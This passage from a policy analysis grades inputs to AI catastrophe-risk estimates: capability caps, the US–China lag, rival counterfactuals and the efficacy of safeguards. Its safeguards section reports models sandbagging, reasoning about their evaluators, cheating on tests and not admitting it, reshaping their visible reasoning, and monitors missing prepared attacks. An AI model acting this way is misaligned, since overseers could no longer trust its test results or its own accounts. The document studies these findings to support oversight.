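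An early date alone is weak evidence of what a party wants. The examiner also needs to know which decision the party is using it to support.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with each new limit conditional on adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely next words.

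Perplexity is precise and easy to calculate, but it is not an ideal anchored input because it depends on how each company divides text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Suppose a model needs 500 bits of information to predict a passage. Dividing the passage into 250 tokens gives 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4, while dividing it into 200 longer tokens gives 2.5 bits per token and a perplexity of about 5.7. If an agreement banned models with a perplexity below 5, the company could comply by using longer tokens, without making its model any worse at prediction. Calculating the score per character would fix this problem, but companies would also have to agree on the test text and make sure that nobody had trained on it.

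A harder problem is that perplexity measures progress only in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress came from later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

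A company could therefore stay within such a limit and keep making its models more capable through later training. The figures may also be unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement, though Zvi doubts this. OpenAI also admits that it had only a small amount of text kept out of training to test on. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several measures, and publishing it gives outsiders new information.

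Time horizons face similar pressure. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies have competed to beat one another's scores. If a high score could stop a project, a developer would have reason to make its system look weaker instead.

### Grade

The grading card's four questions get different answers for the three parts of the input.

| Question | Present capability | Growth rate | Danger level |
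|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it now? | Partly: the error on long tasks is large | Yes: the data point to a doubling every four to seven months | No: it is a choice |
| Can an outsider measure it? | Partly: unreleased models need the developer's permission | Partly: unreleased models can change the trend | No |
| Does the measurement concern the quantity in the model? | Partly: test tasks are tidier than real work | Partly: reliability on real work may grow more slowly | No |
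| Would a false value come to light in time? | Partly: developers may hold back their strongest models | Partly: a year separates the two rates only if tests can measure long tasks | No: the evidence might be the catastrophe itself |

The timelines input, h, is free until the panel defines the dangerous level of capability. If the panel defines that level as performance on a specified set of tasks at a stated success rate, h becomes partly anchored for the next year or two. Over a decade, h is close to free again, because it depends on whether the trend in performance continues far beyond what researchers have measured.

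## The rival's capability and what it would do otherwise

Changing the timelines input changes the size of the estimated risk, but changing the rival counterfactual, q, can turn the risk into a benefit. A state with a dangerous project can argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same system, so its own project makes a catastrophe less likely. The argument is sound if the numbers support it, but it depends on one number that is easy to leave out.

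### When going ahead lowers the risk

A project's marginal risk is the risk it adds compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a state's project has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe and its rival's would have a 2% chance. If the state's project would replace the rival's, its marginal risk is 1% − q × 2%, where q is the probability that the rival would go ahead if the state did not. At q = 0.9 the marginal risk is −0.8%, so the project lowers the overall risk. At q = 0.5 it is zero, and at q = 0.3 it is +0.4%. The panel's decision can therefore depend on q even if everyone agrees on how dangerous each project is.

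All of this assumes that the rival stops. If there is a 0.9 probability that the rival builds anyway, the total risk is 2.8%, nearly the sum of the two separate risks. If the state held back, the risk would be 1.8%, so its project adds one percentage point.

The calculation therefore needs a second probability, the chance that the rival builds even though this state goes ahead. Calling it q′ gives:

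marginal risk = own risk − (q − q′) × rival's risk

| Chance the rival builds if this state holds back (q) | Chance it builds if this state goes ahead (q′) | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | +0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +1% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | +2.2% |

In the bottom row, the project provokes a rival that would probably have held back.

With these risks, going ahead makes the world safer only if it cuts the rival's chance of building by more than 50 percentage points. In general, the cut has to exceed the state's own risk divided by the rival's. A party can therefore also make going ahead appear to reduce risk by claiming that its rival is more reckless. If the rival's project had a 4% risk, a cut of 25 points would break even, and if it had a 1% risk, no cut could produce a benefit. The panel should make the party estimate both projects'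 risks with the same model and the same kind of evidence.

So far there is little sign that one state going ahead stops the others. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese companies have kept building throughout. Supporters of racing could reply that the first state to have superintelligence could stop the others. Katzke and Futerman argue that it could do so only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. They add that the risk of losing control is also highest, in theory, when growth is very fast. A state that assumes a low q′ because it expects to stop its rivals this way can't keep its own risk at 1% without explaining why.

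### The gap between public models

Outsiders can measure how far the rival's public models lag behind. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also estimates the lag, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a range for it in a report that the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation.

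Other estimates compare scores instead of dates. Business Today (2026) reported one from Stanford's AI Index, and The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported one from Bloomberg Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* quoted scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
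|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models from any country, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on CAISI's tests, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's data | The same model on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CNAS, in Huxiu | Chinese and American AI, 2026 | 3 to 12 months |
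| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American AI, December 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford, in Business Today | Scores of the top models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | Scores on the LiveBench test, October 2026 | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Claude Fable 5.2 (65 points) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (47), November 2026 | 28% |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of tests matters. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from the test results. It gives equal weight to five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. On that scale, DeepSeek's model performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, the model looked about as capable as two American models released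 about two months earlier.

CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so developers had less chance to train on them. On one of the two, which required rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public university mathematics contest, both scored 96%. A party that wants the gap to look small can choose familiar tests that every good model passes. CAISI's approach seems the better guide to the gap, although CAISI is part of one of the two competing governments. In July it reached a similar verdict on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, calling it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier.

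The percentages are much less useful, because they don't translate into time. The 3% gap on LiveBench was the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and a model might close it in a week or a year. The 28% gap a month later came from a different index that had just changed its methods, and by then American companies had released stronger models. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the smaller figure as a record low in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

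Even a careful estimate of the lag in months has a wide margin of error. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as an OpenAI model from April. That implies a lag of seven and a half months. But the confidence interval for the score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The low end roughly matches an American model from January 2025 and the high end roughly matches one from July, so the lag could be between five and ten months.

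The average lag may also be the wrong thing to measure. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its results in a coding test. It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Days later, British and American government testers found a large gap in hacking ability. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

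But Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it access. If a catastrophe scenario required only that level of skill, the rival would already be capable enough, however far behind it was on average. The examiner should ask when the rival will reach the capability the scenario requires, just as with timelines.

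### Distillation and the reasons for the gap

The cause of China's progress matters for q because it affects how China would fare if the United States slowed down. According to Tom's Hardware, many people attribute much of Chinese laboratories' recent progress to distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), though several leading laboratories deny this. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea, quoted in The Straits Times, instead credited growing expertise and researchers' skill at adapting models to Chinese chips.

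If Lea is right, Chinese companies would keep advancing while the United States held back, which supports a high q. If distillation matters more, they would have fewer new American models to learn from and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely, about twice the present lag. That figure covers more than distillation, because following also lets Chinese companies reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training data more cheaply, and benefit from published research and stolen secrets.

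The difference could decide a case. Suppose a panel wants to know whether China would build a comparable system within a year of when the American one would have been ready. It would if the lag were six or seven months, but not if it were 13 or 14. A frontrunner arguing for a high q would use the present lag, but that is the lag when the frontrunner keeps going.

ChinaTalk concludes that an American slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. That depends on how well Chinese laboratories would adapt, which nobody has observed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain the model's weak hacking results. One plausible reason is that American companies block much hacking work in their public models, leaving less of it to copy. But the results would also be weak if the laboratory had focused on other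 skills.

A slowdown in Chinese progress now would not show whether that progress depended on distillation, because it could have either of two causes. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and at around the same time the US government tightened Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, the chip restrictions have reportedly delayed releases by Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, and in a policy paper it urged the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up.

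### What the public gap leaves out

Public models don't show what each country's laboratories have in private. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If American companies held every model back for an extra three months and Chinese companies did not, a measured gap of seven months would shrink to four even if China made no extra progress. Chinese companies could also be holding models back.

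Parties sometimes fill this gap with other evidence of national strength. Qian finds several such arguments weak in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds back its AI companies. Reports of researchers returning to China are also misleading, since 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. An examiner can accept figures like these only if the party shows how they change the expected date of the rival's system.

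A party can also accept the measured gap but avoid drawing any conclusion from it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. He said companies could do this without giving up the American lead. But a passage that Qian quotes limits the slowdown to the size of the lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if it went on longer. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The panel should ask for that number in advance. Otherwise a frontrunner can refuse to slow down because its lead is small, then refuse again when the lead is large because losing it would be dangerous.

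Freedom Bunker reports that in November Amodei put the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. The delay matters more in Anthropic's race with other American companies, because they are rarely more than a few months apart. A company's nearest rival may be another company in the same country. The company's q can be high even when its government's q is low, because the government can restrain all of its companies together.

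The same estimate of the American lead can support very different policies. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead. He therefore wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and a serious attempt at a deal with China. If that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would show how China responds to restraint, which is evidence about q that no benchmark can provide.

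### What China intends

American officials often describe the contest as settled fact. In September, President Trump opposed slowing AI down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described the two countries as "locked in a contest" in *Two Loops* (2026). In 2024 it had recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

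Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung dispute this picture in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence before the United States, at least from what it says and does in public. They add that neither country has the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling powerful chips to China, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do.

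Rendall and colleagues suspect that some people who promote the idea of a race believe in it and that others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and gain from policies that favour competition. That is a reason to check the companies' evidence, but it doesn't show that China isn't racing. Public silence is also weak evidence that a state isn't racing, because a state with a secret programme would keep quiet. Their own paper cites a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

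Most statements on the other side show rivalry in AI generally. A country can want better factories, weapons and chatbots without wanting a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. The commission's own 2026 paper describes the two national strategies as divergent. On the public evidence, Rendall and colleagues have the better case about Beijing's current aims.

But that does not make q low, because a Chinese company could build a comparable system to win customers, without any state plan. If Chinese companies stay seven months behind, by the end of a two-year assessment they will have matched any American system from its first 17 months. China's intentions matter more for whether it would restrain those companies if the United States restrained its own.

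American conduct could change those intentions. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if belief in a race spreads. Katzke and Futerman argue that informed, rational states would race only if they expected others to. They also think inspectors could verify restraint because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful now that companies build the most advanced systems and sell them to the public. If verification worked, it would lower q without anyone having to guess what Beijing wants.

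### The missile gap

Khrushchev's boast about missile production contributed to an American belief, from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles (the "missile gap"). In an August 1958 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready by 1961 or 1962. They based this on what Soviet industry could produce, because they had little evidence of how many missiles Soviet leaders had decided to build.

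By June 1961, the official estimate of the current Soviet force was 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force put the number higher, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. In September, after satellites had photographed more of the country, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25, still well above the true figure of 4.

The Air Force would operate most of the missiles built in response, so it had the most to gain from a high estimate. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and had reason to prefer a low one. Each service's estimate suited its interests, though each may also have believed its own. The lower estimates turned out to be closer, but it isn't safe to assume that estimates of a rival are exaggerated. In 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949.

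The 1958 estimate went wrong by presenting a possible production rate as a forecast. A party makes the same mistake if it treats a seven-month lag as proof that China will build a dangerous system seven months after the United States. Satellites settled the missile question because launch sites are large and don't move. As Rendall and colleagues note, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and no photograph would show how China would respond to an American pause.

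### Rules that depend on rivals

Some rules already excuse a developer from a precaution because of what others have done. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but it exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free.

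The exemption depends on a model that already exists, so nobody has to forecast what a rival will do. But someone still has to decide which model is inferior. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, GPT-5.4 mini scores 749 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999. GPT-5.4 mini would probably qualify, although its margin of error overlaps with DeepSeek's, and Opus 4.6 clearly would not. On the tests that DeepSeek chose, its model is about as capable as Opus 4.6, so a developer could argue that Opus 4.6 should be exempt too.

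OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

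The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was looser about what could trigger a change. It let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Outsiders can check whether a competitor has released a system, but judging whether one is about to pass a threshold requires a forecast, and the company making that forecast benefits from it. Companies revise these documents, so an examiner should use the version in force at the time of the assessment.

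Clauses of this kind treat the competitor's system as fixed and count only the extra risk from the company's own system. If several companies do this in turn, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total keeps growing. A panel therefore needs to see the total risk as well as each project's share.

### Grade

| Question | Gap between public models | Unreleased models | Response to restraint |
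|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it now? | Yes: most careful estimates fall between four and nine months | Partly: each developer can test its own | No |
| Can an outsider measure it? | Yes: anyone can download and test open-weight models | No, unless the developer gives access | No |
| Does the measurement concern the quantity in the model? | Partly: it shows when the rival could build, not whether it would | Partly, for the same reason | No: there is no measurement |
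| Would a false value come to light in time? | Yes: new models appear every few months | Partly: only if the developer releases the model in time | No: if the state goes ahead, nobody learns what restraint would have done |

The gap between public models is known well enough to refute a claim that China is several years behind or has already caught up in every field. Evidence can't settle what the rival would do otherwise, because that depends on decisions the rival may not have made yet. A party that claims a negative marginal risk should have to submit q and q′ separately, with its evidence that going ahead would stop the rival. Without that evidence, the panel has no reason to subtract anything from the project's own risk.

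## How well safeguards work

A project's own risk depends heavily on safeguard efficacy, s, the share of dangerous failures that safeguards stop. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter their inputs and outputs, monitor what AI agents do, and restrict what those agents can access. Anyone with enough access can test these measures now, so s seems easier to determine than a rival's intentions. However, tests support high values of s only under conditions that often don't hold, and developers control most of the tests.

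### What a clean test record supports

The top of the range matters most, since raising s from 95% to 99% divides the estimated risk by five. In this table, the other inputs keep their middle values from the reference model.

| Claimed efficacy (s) | Share missed | Risk of catastrophe | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1% | 15 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5% | 30 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 60 |
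| 99% | 1% | 0.05% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.005% | 3,000 |

The last column is based on the chance that n independent trials all pass, which is (1 − f)ⁿ if safeguards fail in a share f of cases. If all n pass, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any f for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit for f of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures, 300 trials therefore support an s of 99%, and 3,000 support 99.9%.

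One failure in 300 trials raises the limit on f to about 1.6%, and the developer would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to support 99%. A developer therefore gains a lot by blaming the failed trial on a faulty set-up, though sometimes that explanation will be true. Repeating the same tasks can also add little evidence. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 results, but if the safeguards respond the same way each time a task is repeated, the results support only about 90%.

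A party also has to state whether its s is a share of attempts or of attackers. In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that skilled attackers got past leading models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each succeeded about 7% of the time. A developer could then truthfully report that its safeguards stop about 93% of attempts, while a critic reports that they stop about half of attackers who try ten times. Under the same assumption, even safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would let through 63% of attackers who tried 100 times.

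The share of attempts that safeguards withstand can be much higher than the share of models whose safeguards never fail. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that the institute (AISI) had overseen 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave and had recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The safeguards therefore held in roughly 97% of attempts, but every model failed at least once.

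### When the 3/n limit stops working

The limit covers only the kinds of failure that the trials sampled, and attackers look for other kinds. In AISI's tests, a retired monitor built on an OpenAI model missed 0.2–0.5% of harmful actions under standard conditions but up to 23% when the researchers prepared the attacks better, according to *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). In the worst case, s falls from at least 99.5% to 77%, which multiplies the remaining risk by at least 46. Running more of the standard tests would only have estimated the lower miss rate more precisely. A newer monitor might do better, and a misaligned system might not prepare as well as the researchers did, but a developer can't assume either.

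Test conditions can also differ from real use. Bengio and colleagues note that developers release models so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data on how they perform. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that some systems resisted requests for help with biological weapons much better than they resisted other harmful requests. A developer that quotes results from its best-defended area will therefore overstate s for the others.

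How well safeguards work also depends on how people access the model. A company can monitor and repair a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that others have downloaded. A value of s measured on the company's service is therefore weak evidence of the value for a released or stolen copy.

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during tests. If it recognises 90% of its tests and behaves well in all of those, only 30 of 300 clean trials are informative, and they support a reliability of 90% instead of 99%. If it recognises every test, the results are no evidence of how it behaves outside them.

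By late 2025, AISI had found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but it had not caught any doing so unprompted. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI later reported that in some cases its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed strategically, or reasoned about how testers were evaluating it and acted in ways that could undermine the assessment. OpenAI added that this doesn't mean the model routinely deceives users. Even if this behavior is rare, it matters to an examiner because nobody knows how many apparently clean trials it affected.

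### Layers that fail together

Because individual safeguards are weak, developers combine several, a strategy called defence in depth. If one layer stops 90% of dangerous failures and a second independently stops 90% of the rest, 1% get through and s is 99%. But s stays at 90% if the second layer misses every case the first missed, and is 95% if it misses half of them.

Assuming that safeguard layers fail independently also lets a developer run far fewer tests. Thirty trials without a failure support a claim that one layer is 90% effective, so 90 such trials, 30 for each of three layers, appear to support 99.9% for the three combined. Testing the whole system would take 3,000 trials without a failure to support the same figure. The 90 trials are enough only if the layers fail independently, which testing each layer separately doesn't show.

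Layers could easily share a weakness. The same company may build them all, train them on similar data, and use similar language models for the AI agent and its monitor, so both overlook the same things. Attackers can also design a single attack to defeat each layer in turn, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this worked. The examiner should therefore ask how often the second layer stopped attempts that got past the first. Measuring that takes about as many trials as testing the whole system. If the first layer stops 90% of attempts, it takes about 300 attempts to produce 30 that reach the second.

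### A bow-tie analysis of loss of control

Safety engineers use bow-tie diagrams to map the barriers around a feared event. The event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive barriers stand between the causes and the event, and other barriers limit the damage afterwards. A bow-tie analysis from June 2026 covers the risk of humans losing control over advanced AI by 2070. It has six threats and 17 preventive barriers, and each barrier has a probability of failing when needed.

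One of the threats is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The analysis gives this a 20% chance of arising. Three barriers then have to fail: training the system to accept correction (60% chance of failure), inspecting and monitoring it (50%), and alignment techniques meant to work on very capable systems (45%). Multiplying the four numbers gives 2.7%. Doing the same for all six threats and adding the results gives about 12.4%. A simulation of 1,000 runs, which drew each number at random from a range, gave a median of 12.8%, with 90% of results between 11.3% and 14.4%.

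Each barrier in the model fails between 40% and 65% of the time, but together they stop about 86% of the danger, measured against the 89% that the probabilities of the six threats add up to before any barrier acts. This result assumes that the barriers fail independently, which the analysis lists among its limitations. If anything that defeated the strongest barrier against a threat also defeated the others, the same inputs would give a risk of 38%, three times as high.

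Little evidence supports the failure probabilities. According to the notes, many are inferences that no source states directly. The 60% failure rate for containment is based partly on informal games in which one person, playing an AI, tries to talk another into letting it out. One source cited for the 45% failure rate for alignment techniques is Carlsmith's 40%, but that was the probability that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Another is experts' overall estimates of AI catastrophe, which already allow for whatever safeguards the experts expected. The analysis also took many of its inputs from the same experts whose estimates it agrees with, though it presents that agreement as reassuring.

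Its sensitivity test changed one group of inputs at a time. The last row of this table is a recalculation from the published inputs.

| What changes | Risk with the most favourable values | Risk with the least favourable values |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of all six threats | 8.2% | 17.9% |
| Alignment techniques (3 barriers) | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| International governance (2 barriers) or shutdown mechanisms (2 barriers) | About 12.1% | About 13.5% |
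| Control over who can use or build powerful AI (1 barrier) | About 12.3% | About 13.3% |
| All 17 preventive barriers together | 6.6% | 20.8% |

When all 17 safeguards are varied together, they affect the model's answer more than the six threats do. The published results make the threats look far more important because the test varied all the threats at once but split the safeguards into small groups and left nine of them out. A party could group its inputs the same way to keep attention off its safeguards.

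The narrow range of results is misleading for a similar reason. The simulation drew each input independently, so high values for some mostly cancelled low values for others. The risk would be 4.3% if every threat and barrier were at the favourable end of its range, and 30% if they were all at the unfavourable end. Someone who is too optimistic about one barrier will probably be too optimistic about others, so this wider range better shows how far a party could shift the risk estimate.

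### What official testers have concluded

Official reviews give no overall value for s. Bengio and colleagues concluded that safeguards improved during 2025 but that their overall effectiveness was still uncertain, partly because the field lacks shared ways to measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the full review that followed in February, said safeguards are useful but do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every setting. It found little evidence of how well they work across the many real-world uses of general-purpose AI.

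AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, but some took much more work to find. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later.

That is a large improvement, but converting it into s requires deciding who the attacker is. Both systems would probably fail against a skilled team with a week to spare, which would put s close to zero. The later system might stop nearly everything tried by a novice who gives up after an hour. The panel has to specify the attacker in advance, as it does the dangerous level of capability for timelines, because otherwise a frontrunner can test against novices while a laggard insists on experts.

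AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The strength of its safeguards depended mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them. A developer therefore can't argue that its next model will be safer because it will be more capable.

Most of this evidence concerns misuse, whereas the reference model covers misalignment. Safeguards against misalignment have to stop the AI system itself, so evidence about monitoring is more relevant. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reported that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated in some of them. When AISI asked the models about the cheating, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Reading their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) didn't reliably reveal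 the cheating either. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a safety argument that relies on a model's own account deserves little weight.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its written reasoning in 61% of cases, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Monitors can rely less on a model's written reasoning as the model gains more control over it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let overseers catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening in the frontier models AISI tests before release, some faster than they had expected.

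This makes good results harder to interpret. OpenAI also reported that Astra triggered about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The model may well have behaved better, but warnings would also be expected to fall if misbehaviour had become harder to see, and the count alone can't separate the two explanations. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work.

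### Who controls the evidence

Developers decide which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and which results to publish. They can use each choice to raise the apparent s without making a false statement. If a developer's safeguards fail 1% of the time, a batch of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but a developer that runs ten batches has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such batch to publish. The examiner therefore needs to know how many trials the developer ran in total, including the unpublished ones.

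Outsiders can seldom fill in what is missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about safeguards, and that no standardised external audits exist. Official testers don't publish everything either. AISI's trends report doesn't compare named models, and Raconteur noted that the institute had published only two detailed evaluations despite testing many more systems. A panel checking a developer's claim may therefore find that a government has tested the system but hasn't published the result.

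The case for outside testing rests mainly on incentives. A developer that finds a serious weakness may have to delay a product, so it has a reason to stop looking early. An independent tester lacks that reason, but it needs enough access to do the job. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that testers who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. Reliable assessment may require access to training data, information about how people use the system, and the model's internal workings.

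An assessment by someone outside the company may still not be independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. These arrangements can also favour quick tests that produce numbers over slower investigations. An examiner should ask who made each of those decisions before giving an outside result more weight than the developer's own.

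Developers have reason to limit testers' access, since deeper access could expose a model to theft or misuse, or reveal trade secrets. Testers keep the content of their tests secret because a developer that learns it can train its model to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic have also complained that the British and American institutes use different tests, according to Raconteur.

Outside testing can itself cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people during an evaluation, one of several such incidents across the industry that year. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

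A developer that knew its safeguards were weak could give all these same reasons. One way to tell the difference is to propose access that addresses the stated concern, such as letting testers examine the model in a secure environment they can't copy it from. A developer worried only about theft should be willing to accept that or suggest something better.

So far, such access is mostly voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on safety measures, but it had no formal means of enforcement. In October, about 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for independent oversight of AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*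 (2026).

### Grade

| Question | Present systems | Future systems |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it now? | Partly: tests can measure failures against specified attacks, but not against every attacker who adapts | No: the systems don't exist yet |
| Can an outsider measure it? | Partly: the developer usually decides how much access to give | No |
| Does the measurement concern the quantity in the model? | Partly: most tests concern misuse, and models may behave differently in real use | No: results from today's systems are only a stand-in |
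| Would a false value come to light in time? | Partly: outsiders often find weaknesses, but a rare and serious failure may come first | Partly: tests before release may reveal it, if the system doesn't recognise them |

Evidence partly constrains s for present systems, but it is better at refuting high values than at proving them. An examiner can reject a claim of 99.9% that rests on 300 trials, or a claim of 99% that multiplies the failure rates of two layers without checking whether they fail together. But no number of trials without a failure can establish 99% against attackers who haven't yet tried.

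Nobody can yet test s for future systems, so its value is unconstrained. A United Nations scientific panel left open whether today's safeguards will work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Safeguards may also improve, so a high value isn't absurd. If a panel is assessing a project over five years, a developer's test record for its current model supports s only until a substantially more capable model replaces it. After that, the developer's value for s is a forecast, and the panel should grade it as one.

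## Whether attack or defence has the advantage
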